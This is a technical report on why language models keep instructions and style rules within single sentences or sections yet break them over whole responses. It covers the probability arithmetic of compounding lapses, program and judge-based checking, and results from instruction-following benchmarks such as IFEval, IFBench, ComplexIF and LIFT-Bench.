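# Local and global adherence to instructions and style rules in language models trained on next-token prediction

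## What it means to keep a rule locally and globally

Users often attach rules to what they ask of a large language model, such as staying under 1,200 words, avoiding a certain punctuation mark, keeping the tone neutral or ending by answering the opening question. Many of these rules apply to the whole response, but the model writes it in small pieces, one after another. Local adherence means keeping a rule in a given sentence or section, while global adherence means keeping it over the whole response. A model can keep a rule locally and still break it globally, and how often that happens depends on the kind of rule, the length of the response and how developers trained the model.

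### How a language model writes

The pieces are tokens, each usually a word or part of a word. Three English words take roughly four tokens, so a 1,200-word text runs to about 1,600. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. It learns these probabilities through next-token prediction: developers show it a text and adjust its parameters so that each actual token becomes more probable, given the tokens before it. The probability of a whole text is then the product of the steps, by the chain rule of probability, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training methods, takes as the definition of such a model:

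P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Each factor in the formula depends on all the earlier text, including the user's request, so the model isn't confined to short-range habits. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) points out that any distribution over texts can be matched by some next-token predictor. If every text in the distribution has exactly four headings, the matching predictor gives zero probability to ending the text before the fourth heading or adding a fifth. The probabilities of opening words also depend on whole texts, because the probability of an opening is the total probability of all the full texts that begin with it. Whether training produces such a predictor is a separate and contested question.

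To produce a response, software draws one token from the model's probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. It repeats this until it draws a special end-of-text token. Each drawn token stays in the response, though many current models first write a draft in a separate reasoning section.

In next-token training, the model predicts each token from the correct text before it, a setup called teacher forcing. For a word in sentence 41 of a training text, that text includes sentences 1 to 40 as the human author (or whoever supplied the example) wrote them. When the model generates text, it instead continues from 40 sentences it wrote itself.

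### What each stage of training scores

A model pretrained to predict the next token in a large body of text learns to continue documents. Given "What is the capital of France?", it may well continue with more questions about capitals. Instruction tuning changes this by training the model further on next-token prediction, using examples of requests and good responses. The loss function is the same, except that developers exclude the request's tokens so that the model learns to predict only the responses. Lambert describes instruction tuning as "a per-token update".

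Instruction tuning changes fewer token choices than one might expect. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, cite earlier work in which a pretrained model would have picked about 78% of the tokens that an instruction-following model picked. In their own experiments, models trained on responses alone, with the requests removed, won more than 40% of comparisons against instruction-tuned models, while untuned models won under 10%. So a model can learn the general habit of answering from responses alone. But a specific rule, such as a ban on one punctuation mark, depends on a handful of token choices, and a model can match a perfectly obedient one nearly everywhere else and still break the rule.

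Preference training relies on judgements of complete responses. In its classic form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, developers train a separate reward model to predict those comparisons, and the language model learns to write responses that earn a high reward. Direct preference optimization (DPO) doesn't use a reward model. *WildTrace* (2026), a benchmark on detecting training data, describes DPO as making the preferred response more likely relative to the less preferred one.

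A newer training stage replaces the reward model with a program check, which is code that tests a response and returns pass or fail. The training recipe in the benchmark *OLMo-Detect* (2026) applies such checks to mathematics answers and explicit instruction-following rules. Code can count em dashes, so a developer can reward a model directly for leaving them out.

A single score for a 1,600-token response doesn't show which tokens were responsible for it. Lambert gives an example with two responses that score 3 and 1. Their average is 2, so every token in the better response receives a credit of +1 and every token in the worse one −1. Similarly, if a 60-sentence text contains one forbidden dash and fails the check while others in its batch pass, training makes all of its tokens less likely, including those in the 59 sentences that kept the rule. Over many samples, the effect on those other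 tokens should roughly cancel out, because they also appear in texts that pass, but the training signal is noisy. Some algorithms train an extra network to estimate how much each token contributed to the score.

On-policy distillation is an exception that has become common in 2026. A teacher model scores each token of text the student model has written by comparing the probability the teacher would have given that token with the student's own. Lambert lists Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 among the models whose developers used it. Whether a method scores single tokens or whole responses can therefore vary independently of whether the model wrote the text, though people tend to conflate the two. Instruction tuning scores single tokens on correct text, reinforcement learning usually scores whole responses on the model's own text, and on-policy distillation scores single tokens on the model's own text.

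### One briefing, five rules

Suppose an office asks a model for a 60-sentence briefing that follows five rules: it must contain no em dashes, keep a plain and neutral tone, have exactly four headings, run to between 1,100 and 1,300 words, and end with a sentence that answers the question asked in the first.

*ScopeIF* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) splits a rule into its scope (the stretch of text it governs), its target (what is measured there) and its range (the permitted values). A scope can be the whole response, every unit of a given kind, a position, or the units that meet a condition. The scheme covers only objective rules, so the rows on tone and on the ending do not fit it perfectly.

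| Rule | Scope | Target | Range | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No em dashes | Every sentence | Em dashes | Zero | Every-sentence rule |
| Four headings | Whole response | Headings | Exactly four | Counting rule |
| Length | Whole response | Words | 1,100 to 1,300 | Counting rule |
| Ending | First and last sentences | Whether one answers the other | Yes | Look-ahead rule |
| Tone | Whole response | Plainness and neutrality | A reader's judgement | Overall tone |

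The dash rule applies to the whole response, and any single sentence can break it. The briefing therefore keeps this rule globally if and only if each of its 60 sentences keeps it locally.

Counting rules can't be checked one sentence at a time, because a single 20-word sentence neither keeps nor breaks a word limit. A text that exceeds an upper limit does so at an identifiable point, such as word 1,301 when the limit is 1,300, or the fifth heading when four are allowed. But when a briefing stops at 900 words and falls short of its minimum, the failure can't be traced to any one sentence. To follow a counting rule, the model has to keep a running total, or something equivalent, and produce the end-of-text token at the right time.

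Under a look-ahead rule, the right choice now depends on text not yet written. Bachmann and Nagarajan use the term "lookahead tasks" for problems in which a model must implicitly work out a later token before an earlier one. The briefing's ending is a mild case. A model that reaches sentence 60 can look back at the question in sentence 1 and answer it without having planned to. Some foresight still helps, because the opening question should be one that the 58 sentences in between can prepare an answer to, and the model has to recognise its last sentence as the last. Writing a line that must rhyme with a fixed final word requires much more foresight.

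A rule about tone is both local and global. One sarcastic sentence can break it, just as one dash can break a rule against dashes. But a briefing made up of 60 neutral sentences can still be slanted by what it includes and leaves out, and checking each sentence separately would not catch that.

Many real rules apply to a named section, but none of the five does. The office might add, for example, that the second section must mention the budget. *On Stable Long-Form Generation* (2026) places three such rules at once on designated sections of a long text: the first word must begin with a given letter, a given keyword must appear, and the content must fit a given theme. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) builds a benchmark around such rules. One of its tasks asks for a document on the Ice Hockey World Championships whose history section must be in German and contain the word "tournament"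 at least three times. The benchmark checks each rule only against its own section.

A rule that applies to one section should be checked only in that section. *IFHierBench* (Mao and Chen, 2026) gives the example of a financial report whose "Highlights" subsection must mention "YoY" (year on year). A search of the full text would count the rule as kept if the term appeared anywhere, even in a report with no such subsection. Mao and Chen also examined prompt templates from applications on GitHub. Of the 606 that specified a structured format, 411 (67.8%) nested one scope inside another.

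### Two meanings of "global"

Writers on this subject use "global" in two senses. In benchmark papers it usually describes scope. Goldstein and colleagues, for example, call a rule global if it applies to the entire response, whatever its length. In everyday complaints about chatbots it describes endurance, meaning whether the model keeps following a rule or slips back into its habits after a few pages. The usual word for this slippage is drift, a fall in adherence as a response or conversation grows longer.

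A rule can be global in how much of the text it covers, or in whether it has to keep its effect late in the text. The word limit covers the whole briefing, but it makes no sense to ask whether the model was still following it in sentence 20. A rule that the fourth section must be in German covers only that section, but it tests whether the instruction still has its effect about 900 words into the text. Only the dash rule and the tone rule are global in both senses, so they are the natural place to look for drift. A high score on whole-response rules is no evidence about whether a model still follows them in sentence 55 if the answers scored were only a paragraph or two long.

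### How small lapses add up

Suppose each of the 60 sentences avoids em dashes with probability 0.99, and that lapses are independent of one another. The chance that the whole briefing is clean is then

0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 0.55

If lapses are independent, a model that keeps a rule in 99% of sentences will still break it in almost half of its 60-sentence briefings. At 95% per sentence, fewer than one briefing in twenty has no lapses. Keeping 95% of briefings clean requires a per-sentence rate of 0.95 to the power 1/60, or about 0.9991, which is fewer than one lapse in a thousand sentences. Bachmann and Nagarajan discuss the same arithmetic for single tokens, where it underlies the argument that errors snowball. That argument counts any departure from one correct answer as an error, whereas most changes of wording in a briefing break no rule.

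Freeburg (2026), in *The Last Fingerprint*, asked four models for essays and explicitly told them not to use em dashes. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 still produced 3.86 per 1,000 words and DeepSeek V3 produced 1.57, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 produced none. If sentences average 20 words, about 93% of GPT-4.1's sentences contain no em dash. But a 1,200-word briefing at the same rate would contain between four and five on average, and if the dashes occurred independently, only about 1% of briefings would have none. For DeepSeek V3, about 15% would have none.

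The two zeros also call for caution, because demonstrating a per-sentence compliance rate of 0.9991 takes a lot of text. Freeburg's main experiment used roughly 10,000 words per model and condition. If the test of the ban was about as large, a count of zero is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as high as 0.3 dashes per 1,000 words. At that rate, only about 70% of briefings would contain no dashes.

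The weak assumption here is that lapses are independent. They may cluster, either because some requests are harder than others or because one dash makes the next more likely. If the average stays at one lapse per 100 sentences but a sentence that follows a lapse has a 50% chance of containing one too, the share of clean briefings rises from 0.55 to about 0.73, because the same number of dashes falls in fewer briefings. With the most clustering possible, one briefing in a hundred has a dash in every sentence and the other 99 have none. With the least, no briefing has more than one dash, and 60% have one. A per-sentence rate of 0.99 is therefore compatible with anything from 40% to 99% of briefings being clean, so anyone who needs the whole-response rate has to measure it on whole responses.

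Drift hardly changes the chance that a whole text is clean. Suppose the chance that a sentence keeps the rule is 0.999 in the first half of the briefing and 0.981 in the second. The average is still 0.99, and the chance of a clean text is 0.546, against 0.547 for a steady rate. Detecting the decline requires recording where the lapses occur. When Freeburg requested 5,000-word essays, GPT-4.1's dash rate under the ban rose to 6.97 per 1,000 words. That could be drift, or longer essays could contain more dashes from the first paragraph on. The averages aren't enough to tell which, because the rate without any ban also rose, from 11.51 to 14.03, and there were only three topics.

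Deviations can cancel under a counting rule, such as a requirement to write between 1,100 and 1,300 words. If the model writes exactly 60 sentences whose lengths vary independently around 20 words with a standard deviation of 6, the total falls in that range about 97% of the time, even if the model never counts words. A consistent bias, such as sentences that average 17 words or a text that ends after 50 sentences, doesn't cancel and can break the rule.

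This arithmetic shows how a gap between local and global adherence could arise, but not how large it is in practice, and researchers disagree about its size. Goldstein and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 scores 0.96 on tasks with section rules and 0.71 on tasks with whole-response rules, while Wen and colleagues hold that rules for specific segments are harder. Anyone who relies on a model will also want to know where in a response the gap appears, what causes it (the instruction's weakening influence, the model's own earlier text, next-token training itself, or a lack of planning), and which remedies close it.

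## Checking and scoring a whole response

To check whether a model follows the briefing's five rules, the office needs a test for each rule and a way to combine the results. Ordinary code can test three of the rules. The other two need a reader. For more than a few dozen briefings, that reader is usually a judge model, which is a language model that receives the response and a question about it and returns a verdict.

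### From rule to check

| Rule | Checked by | Check | To settle beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| No em dashes | Program | Search for the character | Does a double hyphen count? |
| Four headings | Program | Count the lines with heading markup | Does the title count? A line in bold? |
| Length | Program | Split the text at spaces and count | Do headings count as text? |
| Ending | Program, then judge | Extract the first and last sentences and ask whether one answers the other | Does a partial answer pass? |
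| Tone | Judge | Several yes/no questions | What counts as plain and neutral? |

A program check gives the same result every time, but it tests only what its author specified. For example, a search for the em dash character will pass a briefing that uses twenty double hyphens in place of em dashes.

Extracting the last sentence to check the ending keeps the other 58 sentences from affecting the judge's verdict. Goldstein and colleagues found that a judge matched human labels better when it received only the text a rule applies to. This can cause errors if the last sentence depends on earlier text ("yes, for the reasons above"), so the judge then needs the final paragraph as well.

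"Plain, neutral tone" is too vague to hand to a judge as it stands. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, give "write with a funny tone" as an example of an instruction with no clear standard. The usual answer is to split the rule into questions on which two careful readers would mostly agree:

- Is every sentence free of jokes, sarcasm and exclamation marks?
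- Does the briefing describe people and proposals without words of praise or blame?
- Does it explain every term that an outsider wouldn't know?
- Where it reports a dispute, does it give each side's main argument?

A judge can answer the first two questions one sentence at a time. For the last, the judge needs the whole text, and ideally the source material, to catch omissions. The office should count the tone rule as kept only if all four answers are yes. If each question counted as a separate rule, tone would make up half of the eight checks.

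Each question should also come with the rule it tests. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) found that, on seven public benchmarks, what a judge received mattered more than which of three judges they used, even though the judges' prices differed by a factor of ten or more. When a system revised its answers using feedback from a judge that had the user's request but not the rules, it followed instructions less well than before the revision.

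### Two scores from the same verdicts

Suppose the office collects m responses, each subject to n rules, and writes sᵢⱼ = 1 if response i keeps rule j and 0 if it doesn't. There are two common ways to add up the verdicts:

Mean rule score = (1/mn) · Σᵢ Σⱼ sᵢⱼ

Perfect-response rate = (1/m) · Σᵢ (sᵢ₁ · sᵢ₂ · … · sᵢₙ)

The product in the second formula is 1 only if the response keeps every rule.

Suppose one model writes ten briefings and each breaks one of the five rules. Each briefing keeps the other four, so the model's mean rule score is 0.8, but its perfect-response rate is 0. A second model writes eight perfect briefings and two that break all five rules, so its mean rule score and perfect-response rate are both 0.8. An office that sends briefings out unedited can use eight of the second model's and none of the first's. An office with an editor might prefer the first model, particularly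 if all ten briefings have the same fault and it is quick to fix.

As with per-sentence rates, the average only sets limits on the share of perfect responses. With n rules and a mean rule score of M, that share is at most M and at least 1 − n(1 − M), or zero if that is negative. For five rules and a mean of 0.95, the share is between 0.75 and 0.95. For twenty rules and the same mean, it is between 0 and 0.95, so the mean is a very poor guide to how many responses are usable.

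Separate rates for each rule help, but they may not distinguish the two models. If the first model breaks each rule in two of its ten briefings, it follows each rule 80% of the time, the same as the second model. It is safest to keep the full grid of results, ten briefings by five rules.

Different papers call the perfect-response rate prompt-level accuracy, hard satisfaction rate, instruction satisfaction rate or task-level pass rate. They also average over rules in slightly different ways, and some pool all rules across prompts, which gives more weight to prompts with many rules.

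### Benchmarks that rely on code

Most work on checking responses with programs builds on IFEval, a benchmark Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2023. Each of its 541 prompts contains one to three rules, drawn from 25 types such as word limits, bullet point counts and a ban on commas, which is similar to the briefing's dash rule. Some of the rules test very little. For example, one prompt sets a limit of fewer than 487 words on a question about who built the first artificial ice rink, so a one-line answer passes.

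Zhou and colleagues noticed that simple checks sometimes fail a response that most people would accept. If an email must end with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts the phrase in bold, the asterisks that mark bold text prevent an exact match. They therefore report both a strict score and a loose one. Loose scoring tests eight versions of each response, which are the original and every version made by removing the asterisks, the first line, the last line, or any combination of these. The response passes if any version does.

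Dropping the first line removes openers like "Sure, here it is:", but it also allows some responses that break a rule to pass. A briefing of 1,310 words would pass the length rule if its first line had at least ten words, and one with five headings would pass if the first line was a heading. Zhou and colleagues warn about the word-count problem and treat the loose score as a supplement to the strict one. In their tests, GPT-4 followed 83.6% of the rules under strict scoring and followed every rule in 76.9% of its responses. Under loose scoring, the share of responses that followed every rule was 79.3%.

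IFEval is now saturated. In June 2026 the leaderboard site LLM Stats listed Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized model with public weights, at 95%. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) had already found that models with only two billion parameters scored above 80%, and argued that developers had overfitted to the 25 rule types.

Their replacement, IFBench, has 58 new rule types on 300 previously unreleased prompts from real users. They wrote a separate set of types, IFTrain, for training. The eight-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model scored 82.4 on IFEval and 28.9 on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues attribute such gaps to overfitting. That is probably part of the cause, but many of the new rules are also harder, such as one that requires two statements for every question. Their training experiments give clearer evidence of overfitting. Models trained on one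 range of numbers (limits of 20 to 40 sentences, say) did worse on another (1 to 20) than models whose training had covered the tested range.

IFBench has remained more useful than IFEval, though it too has become less useful. In May 2026 Ai2 (2026), the research institute that created it, reported a top score of 82.9%, for xAI's Grok 4.20. Claude Opus 4.7 and two other Claude models scored between 54% and 59%, even though Opus 4.7 ranked near the top for general ability. The benchmark therefore still separated models, and it ranked them differently from general tests. By November the best score on the *IFBench Benchmark* leaderboard, run by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, had risen only slightly, to 83.3%. The firm once counted IFBench towards its main index of model ability, but its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* now lists IFBench among the additional evaluations.

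### Benchmarks that rely on judges

Code can't check most of what people ask for, so a second group of benchmarks uses judge models. *FollowBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) starts from a plain request and adds one rule at a time, up to five. For example, a request for five films becomes one for five Chinese films, then for five Chinese films released before 1990. The share of GPT-4's responses that followed every rule fell from 84.7% with one rule to 61.9% with five, while the average share of rules followed fell only to 72.3%. If each rule had been followed independently 72.3% of the time, only about 20% of the five-rule responses would have followed all five, so the failures must have been concentrated in the same responses.

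Jiang and colleagues also compared the verdicts of their judge, GPT-4, with the majority verdict of three human experts on 100 cases. GPT-4 agreed with the majority 88% of the time when its prompt listed every intermediate version of the request, and 79% when it didn't. When they instead asked it to rate the response's overall quality out of ten, and counted anything above five as a pass, agreement fell to 67%. General quality ratings are therefore a poor substitute for checking each rule. The experts agreed with one another 85% of the time, which suggests that some of these rules are unclear even to people.

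Checklist benchmarks come with yes/no questions written in advance for each prompt. *InFoBench*, from 2024, split 500 instructions into 2,250 such questions. *CFBench* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) did the same for 1,000 Chinese prompts with about four rules each, and marked every requirement as primary or secondary. In addition to the two usual scores, it reports a third that passes a response if it meets all the primary requirements and more than 60% of the secondary ones. This score might suit an office that can accept a briefing of the wrong length but not a slanted one.

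The best model in their results, DeepSeek-R1, followed 91% of the rules and had a perfect-response rate of 70%. That rate was 87% on the easier half of the prompts and 52% on the harder half. These results end in early 2025 and FollowBench's end in 2023, so neither shows how well current models perform. Newer benchmarks still use the methods of both studies.

### ComplexIF

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined both kinds of check in *COMPLEXIF*, a benchmark that appeared in November. Each program-checked task is a conversation of four to ten user turns, with rules added along the way. The judged tasks also include single requests and rules set before the conversation begins. The tested model writes only the final response, which must follow every rule. To exclude impossible tasks, Xu and colleagues kept a task only if a strong model, GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6, met all its rules at least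 once in eight tries.

| | Program-checked split | Judged split |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,245 | 1,471 |
| Rules per task | 1 to 3 | 1 to 20 (median 6) |
| Typical rule | A keyword at an exact position | A persona, an audience, a tone |
| Share of rules kept, average of 14 models | 37.5% | 90.6% |
| Highest perfect-response rate | 48.4% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 76.5% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Lowest perfect-response rate | 11.9% (Qwen3 32B) | 53.0% (Qwen3.5 4B) |

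The program-checked rules come from IFBench and are hard to follow even one at a time. One requires a story of 26 sentences that begin with the letters A to Z in order. The twelve models other than Google's two Geminis failed it in all 369 attempts. Qwen3.5 27B scored 22% here, compared with 95% on IFEval. The briefing's rules are much more ordinary, so these percentages don't predict how often a model would get the briefing right.

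**Number of rules.** On the program-checked split, the average perfect-response rate fell from 33.4% with one rule to 20.5% with two and 12.5% with three, while the share of individual rules followed stayed between 33% and 40%. Each extra rule therefore gave a response another way to fail without making the other rules harder to follow. The perfect-response rate still fell less than it would have if failures were independent, by about three percentage points with two rules and six with three. Xu and colleagues attribute this to some tasks being hard whatever the rule, and they found that every model failed on 36% of the 1,168 tasks they analyzed.

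Conversation length had no measurable effect between four and ten turns, and models kept rules from the first turn as often as recent ones. However, Xu and colleagues point to another benchmark, *SEQUOR*, in which accuracy fell over 50 turns. The four-to-ten-turn result is also weak evidence about drift within a single long text, because the Qwen3.5 models' final responses without reasoning averaged about 700 tokens, less than half the length of the briefing.

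Letting a model write out its reasoning before answering raised Qwen3.5 27B from 22.3% to 37.6% and the smaller Qwen3.5 9B from 16.0% to 28.0%. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 120B rose from 12.7% at low reasoning effort to 23.1% at high. The Qwen models used seven or eight times as many tokens with reasoning, and GPT-OSS used about five times as many at high effort as at low. Xu and colleagues suggest that models use the extra text to plan around the rules and check them, but didn't test this.

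These gains also make the main ranking harder to interpret, because the proprietary models ran with reasoning on and nearly all the open-weight models ran with it off. With reasoning on, Qwen3.5 27B would have beaten Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 31.5%.

**Choice of judge.** Xu and colleagues had three judges score the same responses. The average perfect-response rate across the 14 models was 68.1% with Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, 64.3% with GPT-OSS 120B and 61.2% with GPT-5.5. The judges ranked the models almost identically (rank correlations of at least 0.97). All three put Claude Opus 4.6 first, so its top rank doesn't depend on its own scoring, though it also helped to write the judged tasks.

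### How far to trust a judge on style

A seven-point gap between judges matters little when choosing between two models, provided the same judge scores both, but it matters to an office that wants to know whether 90% of its briefings are neutral. Agreement on single verdicts is also weaker than it looks. Pairs of judges in ComplexIF agreed on 93% to 95% of items, but about 90% of items pass, so two judges would agree on roughly 85% by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.53 and 0.64.

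*MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) compared judges with human labels on 653 rules, each of which a response had fully kept, partly kept or broken. The most accurate judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave the right label 85.8% of the time. But a judge that labelled every rule "fully kept" would have scored 85.0%, because that was the right label for 555 of them. The paper therefore also reports macro-F1, which gives the three labels equal weight. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning scored highest on that measure, with 0.64, compared with about 0.31 for labelling every rule "fully kept".

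Most judges labelled partly kept rules as kept more often than as partly kept. Lee and colleagues don't report accuracy for style rules separately, but a tone rule is especially easy to keep in part. A typical case is a briefing with 58 neutral sentences and two loaded ones, which many judges would probably pass. If 70 of 100 briefings are neutral, and the judge passes all of those and half of the rest, the office will see a score of 85%. The same bias may explain some of the gap between ComplexIF's two splits, though surely not most of it.

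Judges can also label the same input differently from one run to the next. Over five runs, GPT-5.2 with reasoning gave inconsistent labels for 14.7% of the rules, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning for 5.2%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning for 2.9%. Haiku's macro-F1 was lower than Sonnet's, however, so a more consistent judge is not necessarily more accurate. Before relying on a judge for tone, the office should label a few dozen briefings by hand, including some that fail, and check how many of the failures the judge catches.

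### Repeated samples and lost positions

Because software draws each token at random, the same request can produce a clean briefing on one run and a briefing with a stray dash on the next. A single response is therefore weak evidence about a model, and ten aren't much better. If eight of ten briefings are perfect, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is 44% to 97%. With 80 out of 100, it narrows to 71% to 87%. Artificial Analysis runs each of its 294 IFBench questions five times. Repeating one request measures performance only on that request, so the office should also vary the topic.

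A benchmark's results depend heavily on how it counts repeated tries. ComplexIF treated a task as possible if at least one of eight tries succeeded. A model that gets a task right 30% of the time has a 94% chance of meeting that standard, but less than a one in ten thousand chance of succeeding on all eight tries.

Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always takes its most probable token, removes most of the randomness but can also change the behaviour being tested. At temperature zero with reasoning on, Qwen3.5 9B got stuck repeating itself on 73% of ComplexIF's program-checked tasks and never produced an answer. With the developer's recommended settings, it ran out of space on only 2%. The office should test with the settings it will use.

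A pass-or-fail verdict leaves out where and how badly a response broke a rule, and more samples won't recover that information. A briefing fails the dash rule whether it has one dash in sentence 3, one in sentence 55 or forty throughout. The first could be a chance slip, the second could be drift, and the third suggests that the instruction never had any effect. A text search already finds the position of every dash, so the check may as well record it. For the counting rules, the check should record the number, since 1,312 words and 2,400 words are very different failures. For tone, the judge can quote the sentence that broke the rule, and a text search can confirm that the sentence is in the briefing.

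A failing verdict doesn't show how close a response came to following an instruction. In one of ComplexIF's examples, the task was to write a poem in which the last word of each sentence had to be the first word of the next. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote four sentences and got two of the three links right, but it ended one sentence with "sea" and began the next with "Sea-light". The program recorded a failure, as it would have for a poem that ignored the rule completely.

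## How much harder whole-response rules are than section rules

LIFT-Bench, by Goldstein and colleagues, offers the most direct comparison of section rules with whole-response rules. Models draft documents on Wikipedia topics, and each task either ties its rules to named sections or applies all of them to the whole text. Sixteen of the 17 models scored lower on whole-response rules, five of them by at least 20 points. But the two kinds of task also differ in ways other than scope, so scope may not explain the whole gap.

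### The LIFT-Bench results

Of the 784 tasks, 604 come with an outline and section rules. Short outlines have about four sections and long ones about nine. Each outline has four versions with increasing numbers of rules, up to 80 per task. The other 180 tasks have no outline and at most ten rules, all applying to the whole response. Code checks the rules on language, capital letters, emoji and keyword counts, while a judge model checks required content, tables, lists and code samples.

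Each model wrote eight responses per task. The scores are close to mean rule scores, except that 10% of the score on outlined tasks depends on following the outline.

| Model | Section rules | Whole-response rules | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.96 | 0.71 | −0.25 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.95 | 0.84 | −0.11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.94 | 0.66 | −0.28 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.94 | 0.81 | −0.13 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.88 | 0.65 | −0.23 |
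| GLM-5.2 | 0.86 | 0.78 | −0.08 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.86 | 0.60 | −0.26 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.59 | 0.71 | +0.12 |

The 17 models average 0.82 on section rules and 0.68 on whole-response rules. A model's score on one type of rule is a poor predictor of its score on the other. GPT-5.5 scores highest on section rules, but five models score higher than it does on whole-response rules.

The two GLM models share a pretrained base and differ only in their later training. They score the same on section rules, but GLM-5.3 scores 18 points lower than the other on whole-response rules. The later training must have caused that difference, so pretraining alone doesn't determine the size of the gap between section rules and whole-response rules.

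### Whether scope causes the gap

Goldstein and colleagues call whole-response rules the hardest regime in their benchmark. GPT-5 nano's results seem to contradict this, but the section tasks contain far more rules than the whole-response tasks, and GPT-5 nano does badly when there are many rules. On short documents, its score falls from 0.71 in the version with the fewest rules to 0.47 in the version with the most. When Goldstein and colleagues compared only tasks with ten rules or fewer, every model except Qwen3.8 did significantly worse on whole-response rules, which implies that GPT-5 nano did too.

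The total number of rules therefore can't explain the drop, and neither can the number that apply to the same stretch of text. GPT-5.5 scored 0.71 on the lighter set of whole-response tasks, which has up to six rules per response. It scored 0.97 or 0.98, depending on document length, on one of the outlined versions, which has up to six rules per section. Raising the maximum from six whole-response rules to ten left its score almost unchanged, at 0.72.

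Other differences are harder to rule out. The outlined prompts list the rules as bullet points under each section's name, whereas the whole-response prompts put them in running prose. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, tested this kind of formatting difference on prompts with 40 and 80 rules. For four of five models, results with prose and with plain lines of text were within about one percentage point. The fifth, Gemini Flash, lost more than ten points with prose at 80 rules. Formatting alone is thus unlikely to explain a 25-point drop in most models, though Eliav tested none of the models in the table above. The missing outline could also matter, because the model has to choose the document's content and length.

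A rule can also become harder or easier when it applies to the whole response instead of one section. One LIFT-Bench rule is to use the word "cards" three to six times. That's easy in one section, but a long document about card games would naturally use the word more often. A rule to include at least one emoji becomes easier, because an emoji in any section satisfies it. Goldstein and colleagues break down their results by rule type only for the outlined tasks, so it isn't clear whether a few types account for most of the drop.

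When a model can break a rule in any section, some drop from the section score to the whole-response score is inevitable. If a model follows a capital-letters rule in 96% of sections, and lapses are independent, it will follow the rule throughout a nine-section document only 69% of the time (0.96⁹ ≈ 0.69). GPT-5.5's scores, 0.96 on section rules and 0.71 on whole-response rules, are close to these figures. The match may be a coincidence, because a model can satisfy many of the benchmark's rules by doing something once, such as including a table.

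The judge is another possible source of error. Its macro-F1 against human labels was 0.73, and most of its mistakes were too lenient. It passed 45 of the 78 responses that people had failed and failed only 6 of the 227 that people had passed. It is probably even more lenient on whole-response tasks, where it has to read the complete text. In a separate test with complete documents, it passed 68 of the 78 failures. Judge errors therefore probably raise the whole-response scores more than the section scores, so the true gap could be larger than the reported one.

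A cleaner experiment would use the same outline in two prompts and apply the same rule to one section in the first and to the whole document in the second. LIFT-Bench contains no such pairs. Its results show that models do worse on whole-response tasks for reasons other than the number of rules, but not that scope is the cause.

The benchmark's outlines may also explain why Wen and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, that rules for specific segments are harder. The headings in an outline mark exactly where each rule applies. Wen and colleagues' scheme also includes rules for units that meet some condition, and a model has to identify those units itself.

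### Rules elsewhere in the document

Goldstein and colleagues also used the outlined tasks to test whether rules for one section interfere with another. They compared sections that had the same number of rules but appeared in documents with more or fewer rules elsewhere. They estimated how much a section's score changed with each step from the version of the document with the fewest rules to the version with the most.

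Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 4.8 lost about 0.4 points per step and GPT-5.5 about 1.5. Smaller models lost more. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 3.5 points per step and GPT-5 nano lost 5.5. Over all three steps, that adds up to between four and five points for GPT-5.5 and more than 16 for GPT-5 nano.

A likely explanation is that a strong model needs only a few of the rules at a time. After it writes the heading "History", the only rules that matter until the next heading are those the prompt lists for that section, so the model can disregard the rest. It can't do this with whole-response rules, because they all apply from start to finish. Goldstein and colleagues give much the same explanation for why this ability doesn't help strong models on whole-response tasks, but they didn't test it.

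### Adding more rules

The briefing has only five rules, but a company's style guide can easily have dozens, most of which apply to the whole text. Eliav asked five models to write short essays under 10 to 160 rules, all of which a program could check. Five of the rules appeared in every prompt and resemble those of the briefing:

- a word-count range
- an exact number of paragraphs
- a required first word
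- a required closing sentence
- a ban on exclamation marks

The rest required or banned particular words. Each model wrote 160 essays at each number of rules.

With 80 rules, three of the models, including Claude Sonnet 5, wrote no perfect essays. Gemini Flash wrote three and Qwen 27B wrote one. With 120 rules, no model wrote any.

Some of this fall is compounding, since every extra rule is another chance to fail. If lapses are independent and reliability stays constant, the perfect-response rate with N rules follows from the rate with ten:

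P(N) = P(10)^(N/10)

The table compares this prediction with what the most and least successful models at ten rules actually did.

| Rules | Claude Sonnet 5, actual | Claude Sonnet 5, predicted | Qwen 27B, actual | Qwen 27B, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 93.8% | (starting point) | 58.8% | (starting point) |
| 20 | 75.0% | 88.0% | 35.0% | 34.6% |
| 40 | 23.8% | 77.4% | 9.4% | 12.0% |
| 80 | 0% | 59.9% | 0.6% | 1.4% |
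| 160 | 0% | 35.9% | 0% | less than 0.1% |

If Claude Sonnet 5's chance of breaking each rule had stayed constant, about 60% of its essays would still have followed every rule when given 80. The share actually fell to zero, so having more rules to break explains little more than a third of the drop. To match the share of perfect essays observed with 40 rules, the average chance of breaking any one rule must have risen from about 0.6% to 3.5%.

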